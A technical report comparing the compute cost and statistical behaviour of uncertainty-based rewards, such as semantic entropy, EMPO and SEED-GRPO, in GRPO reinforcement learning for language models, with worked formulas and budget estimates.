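# The cost of uncertainty-based rewards in reinforcement learning: sampling, embeddings and hidden-state probes compared

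## Uncertainty rewards and where their cost comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling answers from it, giving each answer a score called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In most work on mathematics, code and question answering, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In a smaller group of methods, the reward depends on the model's uncertainty, for example on how much its answers to the same question disagree or how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Many of these methods need an uncertainty estimate for each training question and must update it as the model changes. The standard estimate, semantic entropy, requires sampling several answers per question and using a second model to compare them in pairs.

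### Why reward certainty, abstention or calibration

A model is more often wrong when it contradicts itself. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers per trivia question from a 30-billion-parameter model and counted the distinct meanings. The average was 1.89 for questions the model got right and 3.89 for questions it got wrong. Agreement is therefore a rough proxy for correctness, and it allows training on questions that have no answer key. But a model can also give the same wrong answer all ten times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, exclude such errors from what their method can detect. An error learned from bad training data produces no disagreement, so a reward for agreement would reinforce it.

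Other researchers want the model to decline when it does not know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that right-or-wrong grading teaches models to guess. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

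If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns *a*, a model with probability *p* of being right does better on average to answer only when *p* exceeds *a*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate abstention rewards cut wrong answers without severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. An uncertainty estimate becomes useful when there is no answer key, or when the trainer wants to reward abstention only on questions where the model is unsure.

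A third kind of reward pays for calibration, meaning stated confidence that matches accuracy. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after its answer. The reward is then

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This peaks at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*², so the model gains by stating its true chance of success and gains again by choosing the answer with the better chance.

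If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, a calibrated coin-flip answer would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with stated confidence 0 would get exactly 0, so the model would learn to give the wrong answer. The method of Damani and colleagues adds only a few tokens per answer and doesn't require comparing answers, but it needs an answer key.

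### Policy, rollouts and GRPO

The model in training is the *policy*, and a *rollout* is one complete answer sampled from it during training. Most of the methods at issue here build on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematical reasoning. Each GRPO step takes a batch of questions and samples a group of *G* rollouts per question from a frozen copy of the policy. It then scores every rollout and converts each reward $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which measures how much better that rollout did than its own group:

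$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of the rollout receives the same advantage. For each token, the update then computes

$$\min\big[\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ are constants that the trainer sets. It averages this quantity over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts of the group, and adjusts the policy to make the result as large as possible. The clip removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update. The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy.

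Suppose 3 of 8 rollouts are correct and correctness is the only reward. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so a correct rollout has an advantage of 1.29 and a wrong one −0.77. If only 1 of the 8 is correct, its advantage rises to 2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where the rewards vary little, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Some variants drop the division. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) gives the model OLMo 3 as an example.

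GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is therefore zero, and the question contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. Any amount added equally to all rewards in a group also cancels out. Semantic entropy is a single number for the whole group, so subtracting it from every rollout's reward has no effect. An uncertainty-based method has to give different rollouts different rewards or apply the uncertainty score elsewhere, for instance to the size of the advantage.

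GRPO modifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which judges each answer against the prediction of a separate value model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO instead judges each answer against the average of its group, so it needs no value model but must sample several answers per question. Shao and colleagues sampled 64. GRPO and its variants are now common, and Wang and colleagues list Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 among the models trained with them.

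### Semantic entropy and its clustering algorithm

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. One could compute it directly over sampled texts, but then paraphrases count as disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capital of France that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over texts is 0.94. Merge the two phrasings and it falls to 0.33, which better reflects a model that is nearly sure. (Both figures use natural logarithms, as do all entropies below.)

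A *semantic cluster* is a set of sampled answers judged to mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* is the entropy of the distribution over such clusters:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x), \qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c} p(s\mid x),$$

where *x* is the question, *c* a cluster and *s* an answer in it.

Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other. An *entailment check* is one run of a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, so each comparison takes two checks, one per direction. The classifier's input includes the question along with each answer, because "Paris" by itself implies nothing about France. The clustering is greedy, meaning it assigns each answer to a cluster once and never moves it.

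1. The first answer forms a cluster of its own.
2. The algorithm compares the next answer with the first member of the oldest cluster, using two entailment checks.
3. If both checks return "entailment", the answer joins that cluster.
4. If not, the algorithm tries the first member of the next cluster, and so on through the list.
5. An answer that matches no cluster starts a new one.

Comparing an answer with one member of each cluster is enough if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Real classifiers are not perfectly transitive, and Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters can depend on the order of the answers, though they saw little harm from this. They checked their classifier against 300 hand labels per dataset and found it was right about 93% of the time on trivia questions and 95% on questions about a supplied passage. Its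 accuracy fell to 61% at a very high sampling temperature, where the answers became nearly nonsensical.

Some of the errors depend on context. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a plain-language account from the Oxford group that developed the method, mentions a case where the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system" although the question depended on the difference. Even so, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) still describes the same greedy clustering.

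Take ten answers that fall into clusters of 6, 3 and 1. The simplest estimate, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, treats each cluster's share of the answers as its probability:

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.$$

Ten answers with one meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give ln 10, about 2.30. Checking every pair would take 45 comparisons. The greedy algorithm takes 12 if the clusters appear from largest to smallest, and 22 if they appear from smallest to largest. In general, the count is Σ *k*·*n*ₖ − *K*, where *n*ₖ is the size of the *k*-th cluster to appear and *K* is the number of clusters.

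The other estimators weight clusters by the probabilities the model assigned to the answers. Getting those probabilities requires no extra computation in GRPO, because a training step already computes the log-probability of every rollout token between sampling and the gradient update (*Not all tokens are needed(NAT)*, 2026). Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version performs about as well.

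### AUROC and ECE

AUROC is one of the two numbers that papers on uncertainty mostly report. It is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. In these papers, the positive cases are usually correct answers, the negative cases are incorrect answers, and the score is confidence, or uncertainty with its sign reversed. Suppose two correct answers have confidences 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones have 0.7 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over texts, across 30 combinations of model and task.

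ECE, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and actual accuracy. To compute it, one sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence and takes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, and acc and conf are its accuracy and its mean confidence. Lower is better.

The two can come apart completely. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% has a perfect ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, because its confidence never separates a right answer from a wrong one. Damani and colleagues have real cases on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

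| Source of the confidence score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by a model trained on correctness alone | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Linear probe on that model's final layer | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| That model's average token probability over the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Stated by a model trained with the calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal vectors, had a fairly low expected calibration error (ECE) but was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The token probabilities were worse on ECE but better at telling right from wrong. The calibration reward did well on both measures and barely changed accuracy (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone).

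ECE can't be computed directly for semantic entropy, because entropy is not a probability. AUROC is a better fit, but the published AUROC figures compare answers to different questions, while GRPO compares only rollouts for the same question. A score can therefore separate hard questions from easy ones very well without helping to choose between two answers to the same question.

### Where the computation goes

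An uncertainty reward can require extra computation to generate samples, judge which ones are equivalent, and run any additional model the method uses.

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the compute of a single answer in total. That figure applies to a deployed system that would otherwise sample once. It does not apply to GRPO, which already generates a group of rollouts that can be used to measure entropy. An uncertainty reward requires extra sampling only when the training method does not generate such a group or when the reward must score individual claims in long text.

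The first is easy to estimate. If a method that samples one rollout per question needs eight to compute the entropy, it has to generate eight times as much text. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of rollouts.

Long text requires even more sampling. Two biographies of the same person may cover different facts in a different order, so comparing them whole reveals little about whether the model is unsure of any one fact. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues used a language model to split each text into claims and write six questions for each claim. They then sampled three new answers to each question, or 18 per claim. Their 21 biographies held 150 claims, so each biography needed about 129 extra answers on average. A GRPO group of eight such biographies would need more than a thousand extra answers,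 and the existing rollouts could not replace them.

Judging equivalence is the part of the computation that grows fastest with the number of answers. A *pairwise judge* is any model or rule that decides whether two answers are equivalent. *G* answers form *G*(*G* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for a group of 8 and 2,016 for the 64 rollouts that Shao and colleagues used. The choice of judge matters as much as the number of pairs. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, because its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters. A dedicated entailment classifier is far smaller than GPT-3.5.

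Methods that avoid pairwise checks often use a different model. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, with texts of similar meaning close together, and it runs once per answer instead of once or twice per pair. A probe takes as input the policy's *hidden states*, the vectors the policy already computes at each layer and token while processing text, so running it adds almost no computation, though training it still requires labelled examples.

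### An illustrative budget

The figures in this budget are the author's own arithmetic, not measurements, and are meant to show proportions. The example training step has 128 questions with 8 rollouts each. Comparing every pair of rollouts takes 28 comparisons per question, and each comparison needs two entailment checks, so a step needs 28 × 2 × 128 = 7,168 checks. By a common rule of thumb, running a model over text takes 2 × parameters × tokens operations. The example assumes a policy with 7 billion parameters and an entailment model with 900 million, the v2-xlarge version of Microsoft's *DeBERTa*, which reads 60 tokens per check.

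| | 20-token answers | 1,000-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 20,480 | 1,024,000 |
| Operations for generation | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Tokens read in checks | 430,080 | 430,080 |
| Operations for checks | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Checks relative to generation | 2.7 times | about 5% |

Generation and the checks take equal compute at 54 tokens per answer. The checks therefore take more compute than generation for short factual answers, but add little for long chains of reasoning. The second column assumes that the classifier reads only a short final answer taken from each rollout. If it had to read both 1,000-token texts in full, the checks would take 1.8 times as much compute as generation.

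Other choices change the ratio considerably. With 64 rollouts per question, it is nine times as high, about 24 for short answers and nearly 0.5 for long ones. Using a 7-billion-parameter language model as the judge, reading the same 60 tokens, would raise the short-answer ratio from 2.7 to 21. The size of the standard classifier is also a little unclear. Both semantic entropy papers give 1.5 billion parameters for the model they call DeBERTa-large, but Microsoft lists that size for DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge. At 1.5 billion parameters, the short-answer ratio is 4.5.

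The budget leaves out the gradient update, which by a similar rule of thumb takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, three times as many as generation. It also leaves out processing the prompt, which takes little compute for a one-line question but a substantial amount when the question comes with a long passage. Both omissions make the checks look like a larger share of the step than they are.

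Treating all operations as equally fast is a bigger distortion. A model must read its weights from memory again for each token it generates, and *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) notes that memory bandwidth often limits generation, while arithmetic speed limits forward and backward passes over finished text. An entailment check is a forward pass over finished text, so it is one of the faster operations.

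By operation count, generation should take at most a quarter of a training step, but *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured 58–71% of the time for a 7-billion-parameter model, and *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found 65–72% in its two settings. At a share of 65%, an operation in generation takes at least five times as long as one in the update. If the same factor held for short answers, the checks would take about half as long as generation instead of 2.7 times as long. This estimate is a guess, because part of the measured time came from a few very long rollouts that held up the rest of the batch, and 20-token answers would not have that problem.

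Kuhn and colleagues made the stronger claim that comparing a pair is much faster than generating even one token from the main model. This is false when counting operations, because two 60-token checks with a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier take six times as many operations as generating one token with their 30-billion-parameter model. The claim may well hold for elapsed time when answering a single user's question, because each new token requires reading all 30 billion weights for one answer. Training generates many rollouts at once, and each read of the weights serves all of them, so the classifier's speed advantage shrinks.

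Greedy clustering also reduces the number of checks. Eight rollouts with one meaning need 7 checks instead of 28, which cuts the short-answer ratio from 2.7 to about 0.7. Clusters of 5, 2 and 1, met in that order, need 9. The count reaches 28 only if the first seven answers all differ in meaning, so the questions where the policy is least certain tend to need the most checks, and a reward that succeeds in making answers agree reduces the number needed as training goes on. The saving depends on yes-or-no verdicts. Kernel language entropy, a generalization of semantic entropy that grades how closely two answers are related, uses a graph of similarities between answers and so needs a score for every pair.

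## How many samples semantic entropy needs

Most studies of semantic entropy sample about ten answers per question. The experiments that support this number measured how well the entropy predicts wrong answers, and ten samples are usually enough for that. They are too few to measure the entropy itself accurately, which matters if a training method uses the value in a formula.

### The two original experiments

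Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open language models, at four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets: CoQA, where the model answers from a passage, and TriviaQA, where it answers from memory. For each question they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and generated a separate answer to grade. They counted that answer as correct if its wording overlapped enough with the reference answer. DeBERTa-large did the entailment checks. The 30-billion-parameter model gave these AUROCs:

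| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Entropy over texts, adjusted for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy's advantage over text entropy is small, and on CoQA it almost disappears (0.675 against 0.673) if only exact matches count as correct. Kuhn and colleagues also tried up to 20 samples on CoQA with the three smaller models and found no significant gain beyond ten. A sampling temperature of 0.5 worked best, because lower temperatures made the answers too similar and higher ones made them less accurate.

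Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test with six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and elementary mathematics, with 400 test questions each. They left out the supporting passages because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question, they sampled ten sentence-length answers at temperature 1 and used GPT-3.5 to judge the answers in pairs. They graded a separate answer sampled at temperature 0.1.

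In P(True), the best baseline, the model is shown its own sampled answers and judges whether a proposed answer is true. Its average AUROC was 0.698, against 0.790 for semantic entropy. A classifier trained on the model's final hidden state reached 0.687, about the same as text entropy. Semantic entropy's advantage over text entropy is much larger here than in the OPT experiments, probably in part because full sentences can be reworded in more ways than short answers.

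These figures do not hold for every set of questions. *BEACON* (2026), which combines 31 features to detect wrong answers, reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on its own benchmark.

### Errors that more samples do not reveal

Extra samples do not help detect errors that the model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time, ten samples will all agree on that answer in 82% of cases, and a thousand samples would only give a more precise estimate of the same low entropy.

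The wrong answers that Farquhar and colleagues scored include consistent errors, so they regard their AUROC as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects inconsistent ones. They also argue that inconsistent errors must be a main category, because the hidden-state classifier can detect both kinds and still did worse than semantic entropy. This argument is fairly weak, because the classifier was a logistic regression trained on 400 examples per dataset and may have been a poor detector.

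Low entropy can also come from the way a model was trained. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models tuned to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain. The opposite problem arises when a question has many right answers, because a model that knows many of them will have high entropy without being wrong. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) built a small dataset of such questions for *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, one of which has 722 acceptable answers.

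### Why small samples underestimate entropy

The discrete estimator uses each meaning's share of the samples as its probability, so a meaning that never appears gets a probability of zero, and its probability is spread over the meanings that do appear. This makes the entropy estimate too low on average. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) identifies these unseen outcomes as the main source of the bias.

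Suppose a policy's answers can have five meanings, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The true entropy is 1.36. The averages below are this report's own calculations over all possible samples.

| Samples | Meanings seen | Total probability of unseen meanings | Estimated entropy | Share of true entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 35% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 67% |
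| 10 | 3.8 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 83% |

Two samples give an estimate of 0 if they agree, which happens 32% of the time, and 0.69 if they don't. An estimate from *n* samples can't exceed ln *n*, so two samples can't give the true value, which is above 0.69.

Real models show the same bias. McCabe and colleagues used the entropy from 100 samples as their reference and tested five instruction-tuned models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four datasets. Estimates from ten samples were too low on average, and weighting the clusters by sequence probabilities did not remove the bias. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.68, which is a typical error of about 1.3. The highest estimate ten samples can give is 2.3. The reference may itself be too low, since it also comes from a finite sample.

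The estimator that Kuhn and colleagues call unbiased averages −log *p*(*c*) over the clusters found. This average would be unbiased if each cluster were drawn independently and its probability were known exactly, but the clusters are distinct by construction, and *p*(*c*) includes only the probability of the sampled texts. McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA* that no unbiased entropy estimator exists in general.

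A partial correction requires no extra samples. In the earlier example of ten answers in clusters of 6, 3 and 1, one answer has a meaning that occurred only once, so the Good-Turing rule estimates that unseen meanings have a total probability of 0.1. The Chao-Shen estimator therefore multiplies each cluster's share by 0.9. It also divides each term of the entropy sum by the estimated probability that ten answers would include that meaning, which gives rare meanings more weight to compensate for those the sample missed. The entropy estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.06.

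On the biomedical questions, this correction reduced the squared error for Llama 3.1 8B from 1.68 to 1.06. McCabe and colleagues' version reduced it to 0.80, but it needs entailment probabilities for every pair of answers, which greedy clustering avoids. However, in simulations with ten samples, McCabe and Huang found that the estimators with the least bias tended to vary most from sample to sample.

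The bias distorts AUROC less than it distorts the entropy values. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and lowering all of them preserves much of that order. This may be why Kuhn and colleagues saw little gain beyond ten samples even though ten-sample estimates are still too low.

### A Bayesian estimator that can stop early

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, replace the sample shares with a range of plausible distributions over meanings. They first suppose that the number of possible meanings, *K*, is known. Their starting assumption is a Dirichlet prior, which in effect gives each meaning α = 0.5 imaginary observations before any sampling. If meaning *j* then occurs $c_j$ times in *N* samples, the expected entropy is

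$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(A+1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha+c_j}{A}\,\psi(\alpha+c_j+1), \qquad A = K\alpha+N,$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large inputs. In the five-meaning example, two samples that agree now give 0.98 instead of 0, and two that differ give 1.13 instead of 0.69. The average is 1.08, much closer to the true 1.36 than the standard estimator's 0.47.

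The estimator also uses the probability that the model assigned to each sampled text. A meaning's probability is at least the sum of the probabilities of the distinct sampled texts that express it. For example, if the model gives the text "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, and with five possible meanings the entropy cannot exceed 0.46. The estimator excludes every distribution over meanings that violates these minimum probabilities and averages the entropy over the rest.

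In practice *K* is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 separate questions, with 100 sampled answers each, to estimate how common each value of *K* is. For a new question, they average over the values of *K* consistent with the number of meanings already seen.

This calculation gives both an expected entropy and a variance. The algorithm keeps sampling answers to a question until the variance falls below a threshold γ. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, but its explanation of γ makes the intended rule clear.) Questions whose entropy is already well determined receive few samples, which leaves more for the others.

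Ciosek and colleagues tested three models on four datasets and report that their method needs 59% as many samples as the standard estimator for the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten. They also compared the estimators with the same number of samples for every question. Averaging their published AUROCs over the twelve combinations of model and dataset gives:

| Samples per question | Discrete estimator | Bayesian estimator |
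|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few samples. A single sample always has a discrete entropy of zero, so the discrete estimator can do no better than chance. With one sample, the Bayesian estimator can still use the probability of the text, and it needs no entailment checks. But for Mistral Small, the largest of the three models, it needed an average of three samples to beat simpler baselines such as P(True). On TriviaQA, the AUROC for the same model was 0.69 with three samples and 0.70 with ten. It may stay this low because the model repeats some errors consistently.

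The extra calculation took about 12 minutes on a CPU, while generating the answers took more than a week on one A100 GPU. Ciosek and colleagues also fixed a bug in the original semantic entropy code that occasionally put identical texts in different clusters because of classifier errors. Comparing the texts directly before running the classifier would prevent this and avoid some classifier checks.

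Estimating *K* from the 200 questions with 100 answers each takes 20,000 samples, about as many as 20 training steps of 128 questions with 8 rollouts each. The estimate may also become outdated as the policy changes during training. The probability bounds are most useful for short answers. A particular 1,000-token chain of reasoning has a probability close to zero, which gives almost no information about the probability of the final answer it reaches.

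### Variable sample counts and fixed groups

Standard GRPO generates the same number of rollouts for every question, so stopping early does not reduce generation. At most, it reduces the number of entailment checks, if the algorithm stops clustering once the entropy estimate is precise enough. The Bayesian estimator can still give a less biased value from a fixed group. Early stopping can reduce generation when a trainer scores the questions once before training.

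GRPO can use a different group size for each question, since it computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each one. Several recent methods vary the group size while holding the total number of rollouts fixed. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets the size by difficulty level. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) moves rollouts from questions that already provide enough learning signal to questions that need more exploration. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) also lets a question's group size change between passes over the data.

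These methods choose group sizes to improve the policy update, not to measure entropy. If a policy gives eight different wrong answers to a question, its entropy is hard to estimate, and the Bayesian rule would probably require more samples. With a correctness reward, the extra samples improve the update only if at least one is correct.

*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts each question's success rate and fixes all the group sizes before generation, so the rollouts can run in parallel. The Bayesian rule checks the variance after every answer, so generation would have to wait for clustering each time. A trainer could reduce the waiting by sampling four rollouts for every question, then adding a second batch for those whose variance is still high.

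Discrete entropy values are also hard to compare between groups with different numbers of rollouts. In the five-meaning example, the same policy's estimated entropy averages 0.92 with five rollouts and 1.13 with ten, so in a reward based on these values, the question with more rollouts would count as more uncertain. Groups of equal size avoid this distortion, but small ones still miss a lot of uncertainty. If a policy gives one answer 90% of the time, all eight rollouts in a group agree 43% of the time, and the discrete estimate is then zero.

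## Semantic entropy from the training rollouts in EMPO and SEED-GRPO

Entropy-Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO) and SEED-GRPO compute semantic entropy from the rollouts that GRPO already samples, so neither has to generate extra answers. EMPO, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, uses no answer key and rewards rollouts that agree with each other. SEED-GRPO (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses an answer key and makes smaller updates on questions where the rollouts disagree.

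### Why an entropy penalty cancels

Subtracting a group's entropy from its rewards has no effect in GRPO. To see why, suppose a trainer replaces each reward $r_i$ with $r_i' = r_i - \lambda H$, where *H* is the entropy of the group and λ is a constant. Then

$$\mathrm{mean}(r') = \mathrm{mean}(r) - \lambda H, \qquad \mathrm{std}(r') = \mathrm{std}(r),$$

$$\hat A_i' = \frac{(r_i - \lambda H) - (\mathrm{mean}(r) - \lambda H)}{\mathrm{std}(r)} = \hat A_i.$$

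The penalty disappears no matter how large λ is. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive weight doesn't help in standard GRPO either, because the weight also multiplies the standard deviation and cancels in the division. A weight has an effect only if the trainer applies it after the division or skips the division.

### EMPO: cluster size as the reward

EMPO gives each rollout its own reward, the estimated probability of its semantic cluster:

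$$r_i = \frac{|c(o_i)|}{G},$$

where $c(o_i)$ is the cluster that contains rollout $o_i$. The rewards then go through the usual GRPO normalization. EMPO trains only on questions whose entropy lies between two thresholds, $\delta_{low} < H < \delta_{high}$, and it drops the KL penalty that normally limits drift from a reference model.

Rewarding each rollout with its cluster's probability lowers semantic entropy only approximately. This reward maximizes $\sum_c p(c)^2$, the chance that two independently sampled answers fall in the same cluster. The exact policy gradient for reducing entropy would use the logarithm of the cluster's probability as the reward. The two objectives usually favour the same answers.

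*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) classifies EMPO as soft majority voting. Ordinary majority voting gives a reward of 1 to rollouts in the largest cluster and 0 to the rest. When a group has two clusters of unequal size, the two methods produce identical advantages, because normalization turns any two-valued reward into the same pair of numbers. With three or more clusters, they differ because EMPO also ranks the minority answers by how common they are.

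When the rollouts in a group all agree or all differ, their advantages are already zero, so the thresholds matter for groups close to those extremes. If two of eight rollouts match and the other six all differ, each of the matching two gets an advantage of 1.73, even though the match may be a coincidence. That group's entropy is 1.91, so a suitable upper threshold would exclude it. If seven rollouts agree and one doesn't, the one that differs gets an advantage of −2.65. That group's entropy is 0.38, so a suitable lower threshold would exclude it and preserve some variety. EMPO still has to generate a full group of rollouts for each excluded question, because it computes the entropy from them.

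### SEED-GRPO: entropy as a scale on the advantage

SEED-GRPO gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then scales the advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \big(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)\big)\, f\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{SE}{\ln G}\right).$$

Here *SE* is the semantic entropy, ln *G* is its highest possible value, and *f* is a function that decreases as entropy rises. The default is a linear *f* with α = 0.02. Like Dr.GRPO, the GRPO variant that is its main baseline, the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

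Chen and colleagues argue that widely scattered answers indicate a question beyond the policy's current ability, where a large update may fit noise. This argument is weaker when the answer key is reliable, as in their experiments. If one rollout is correct and seven others give different wrong answers, the correct one provides rare and useful information, but SEED-GRPO shrinks the update that would reinforce it. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (2026) also criticizes the use of semantic entropy in policy optimization.

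The entropy estimate, from Kuhn and colleagues, averages −log *p*(*c*) over the *K* clusters found. It gives every cluster equal weight, so one stray answer has a large effect. If seven of eight rollouts match, the estimate is 1.11, more than half the maximum of 2.08, while the discrete entropy is 0.38.

The size of the advantages also depends on how the method computes *p*(*c*). The printed formula adds up the model's probabilities for the full texts of the rollouts in each cluster, but Chen and colleagues state that the entropy runs from 0 to ln *G*, which is true only if the cluster probabilities sum to 1. With raw text probabilities, a group of eight 500-token rollouts with an average log-probability of −0.105 per token (a typical token probability of 0.9) would have an entropy of about 51 even if all eight agreed. If *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, the advantages would then shrink by about half,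 and the amount would depend mostly on the length of the rollouts. If *p*(*c*) were instead the share of rollouts in each cluster, even total disagreement would shrink the advantages by only 2%.

### Both methods on one group

If eight rollouts fall into clusters of 5, 2 and 1, the discrete entropy, which EMPO compares with its thresholds, is 0.90. EMPO gives the rollouts in these clusters rewards of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 respectively. Across the eight rollouts, the rewards have a mean of 0.469 and a standard deviation of 0.205.

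For SEED-GRPO, the example uses cluster shares. It also assumes *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*, because the paper describes the function as linear but doesn't give its formula. The entropy estimate is (0.47 + 1.39 + 2.08)/3 = 1.31, or 63% of the maximum, so the scaling factor is 1 − 0.02 × 0.63 = 0.987.

| Cluster | EMPO advantage | SEED-GRPO advantage if the cluster of 5 is correct | SEED-GRPO advantage if the cluster of 2 is correct |
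|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rollouts | +0.76 | +0.370 | −0.247 |
| 2 rollouts | −1.07 | −0.617 | +0.741 |
| 1 rollout | −1.68 | −0.617 | −0.247 |

EMPO's advantages are the same whichever answer is correct. In SEED-GRPO, the answer key determines which rollouts become more likely, and entropy changes only the size of the update. Without entropy scaling, the SEED-GRPO advantages would be 0.375 and −0.625 in the first case and 0.75 and −0.25 in the second, so the scaling makes almost no difference here.

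### Deciding which answers match

On math problems, both methods compare only the final answers. The model is prompted to put its answer inside a box command so that a program can extract it. EMPO passes pairs of outputs to math_verify, a library that extracts the answers and checks whether they are mathematically equal. SEED-GRPO puts two rollouts in the same cluster if their final answers are identical. If the code compares the answers as plain text, it will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different and overestimate the entropy.

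Neither rule needs a second model, and the correctness reward already requires extracting the answer. But He and colleagues point out that many general tasks have no suitable way to extract and compare answers. Chen and colleagues note that their own method has the same problem with open-ended questions, and suggest using language models or embedding models to form the clusters.

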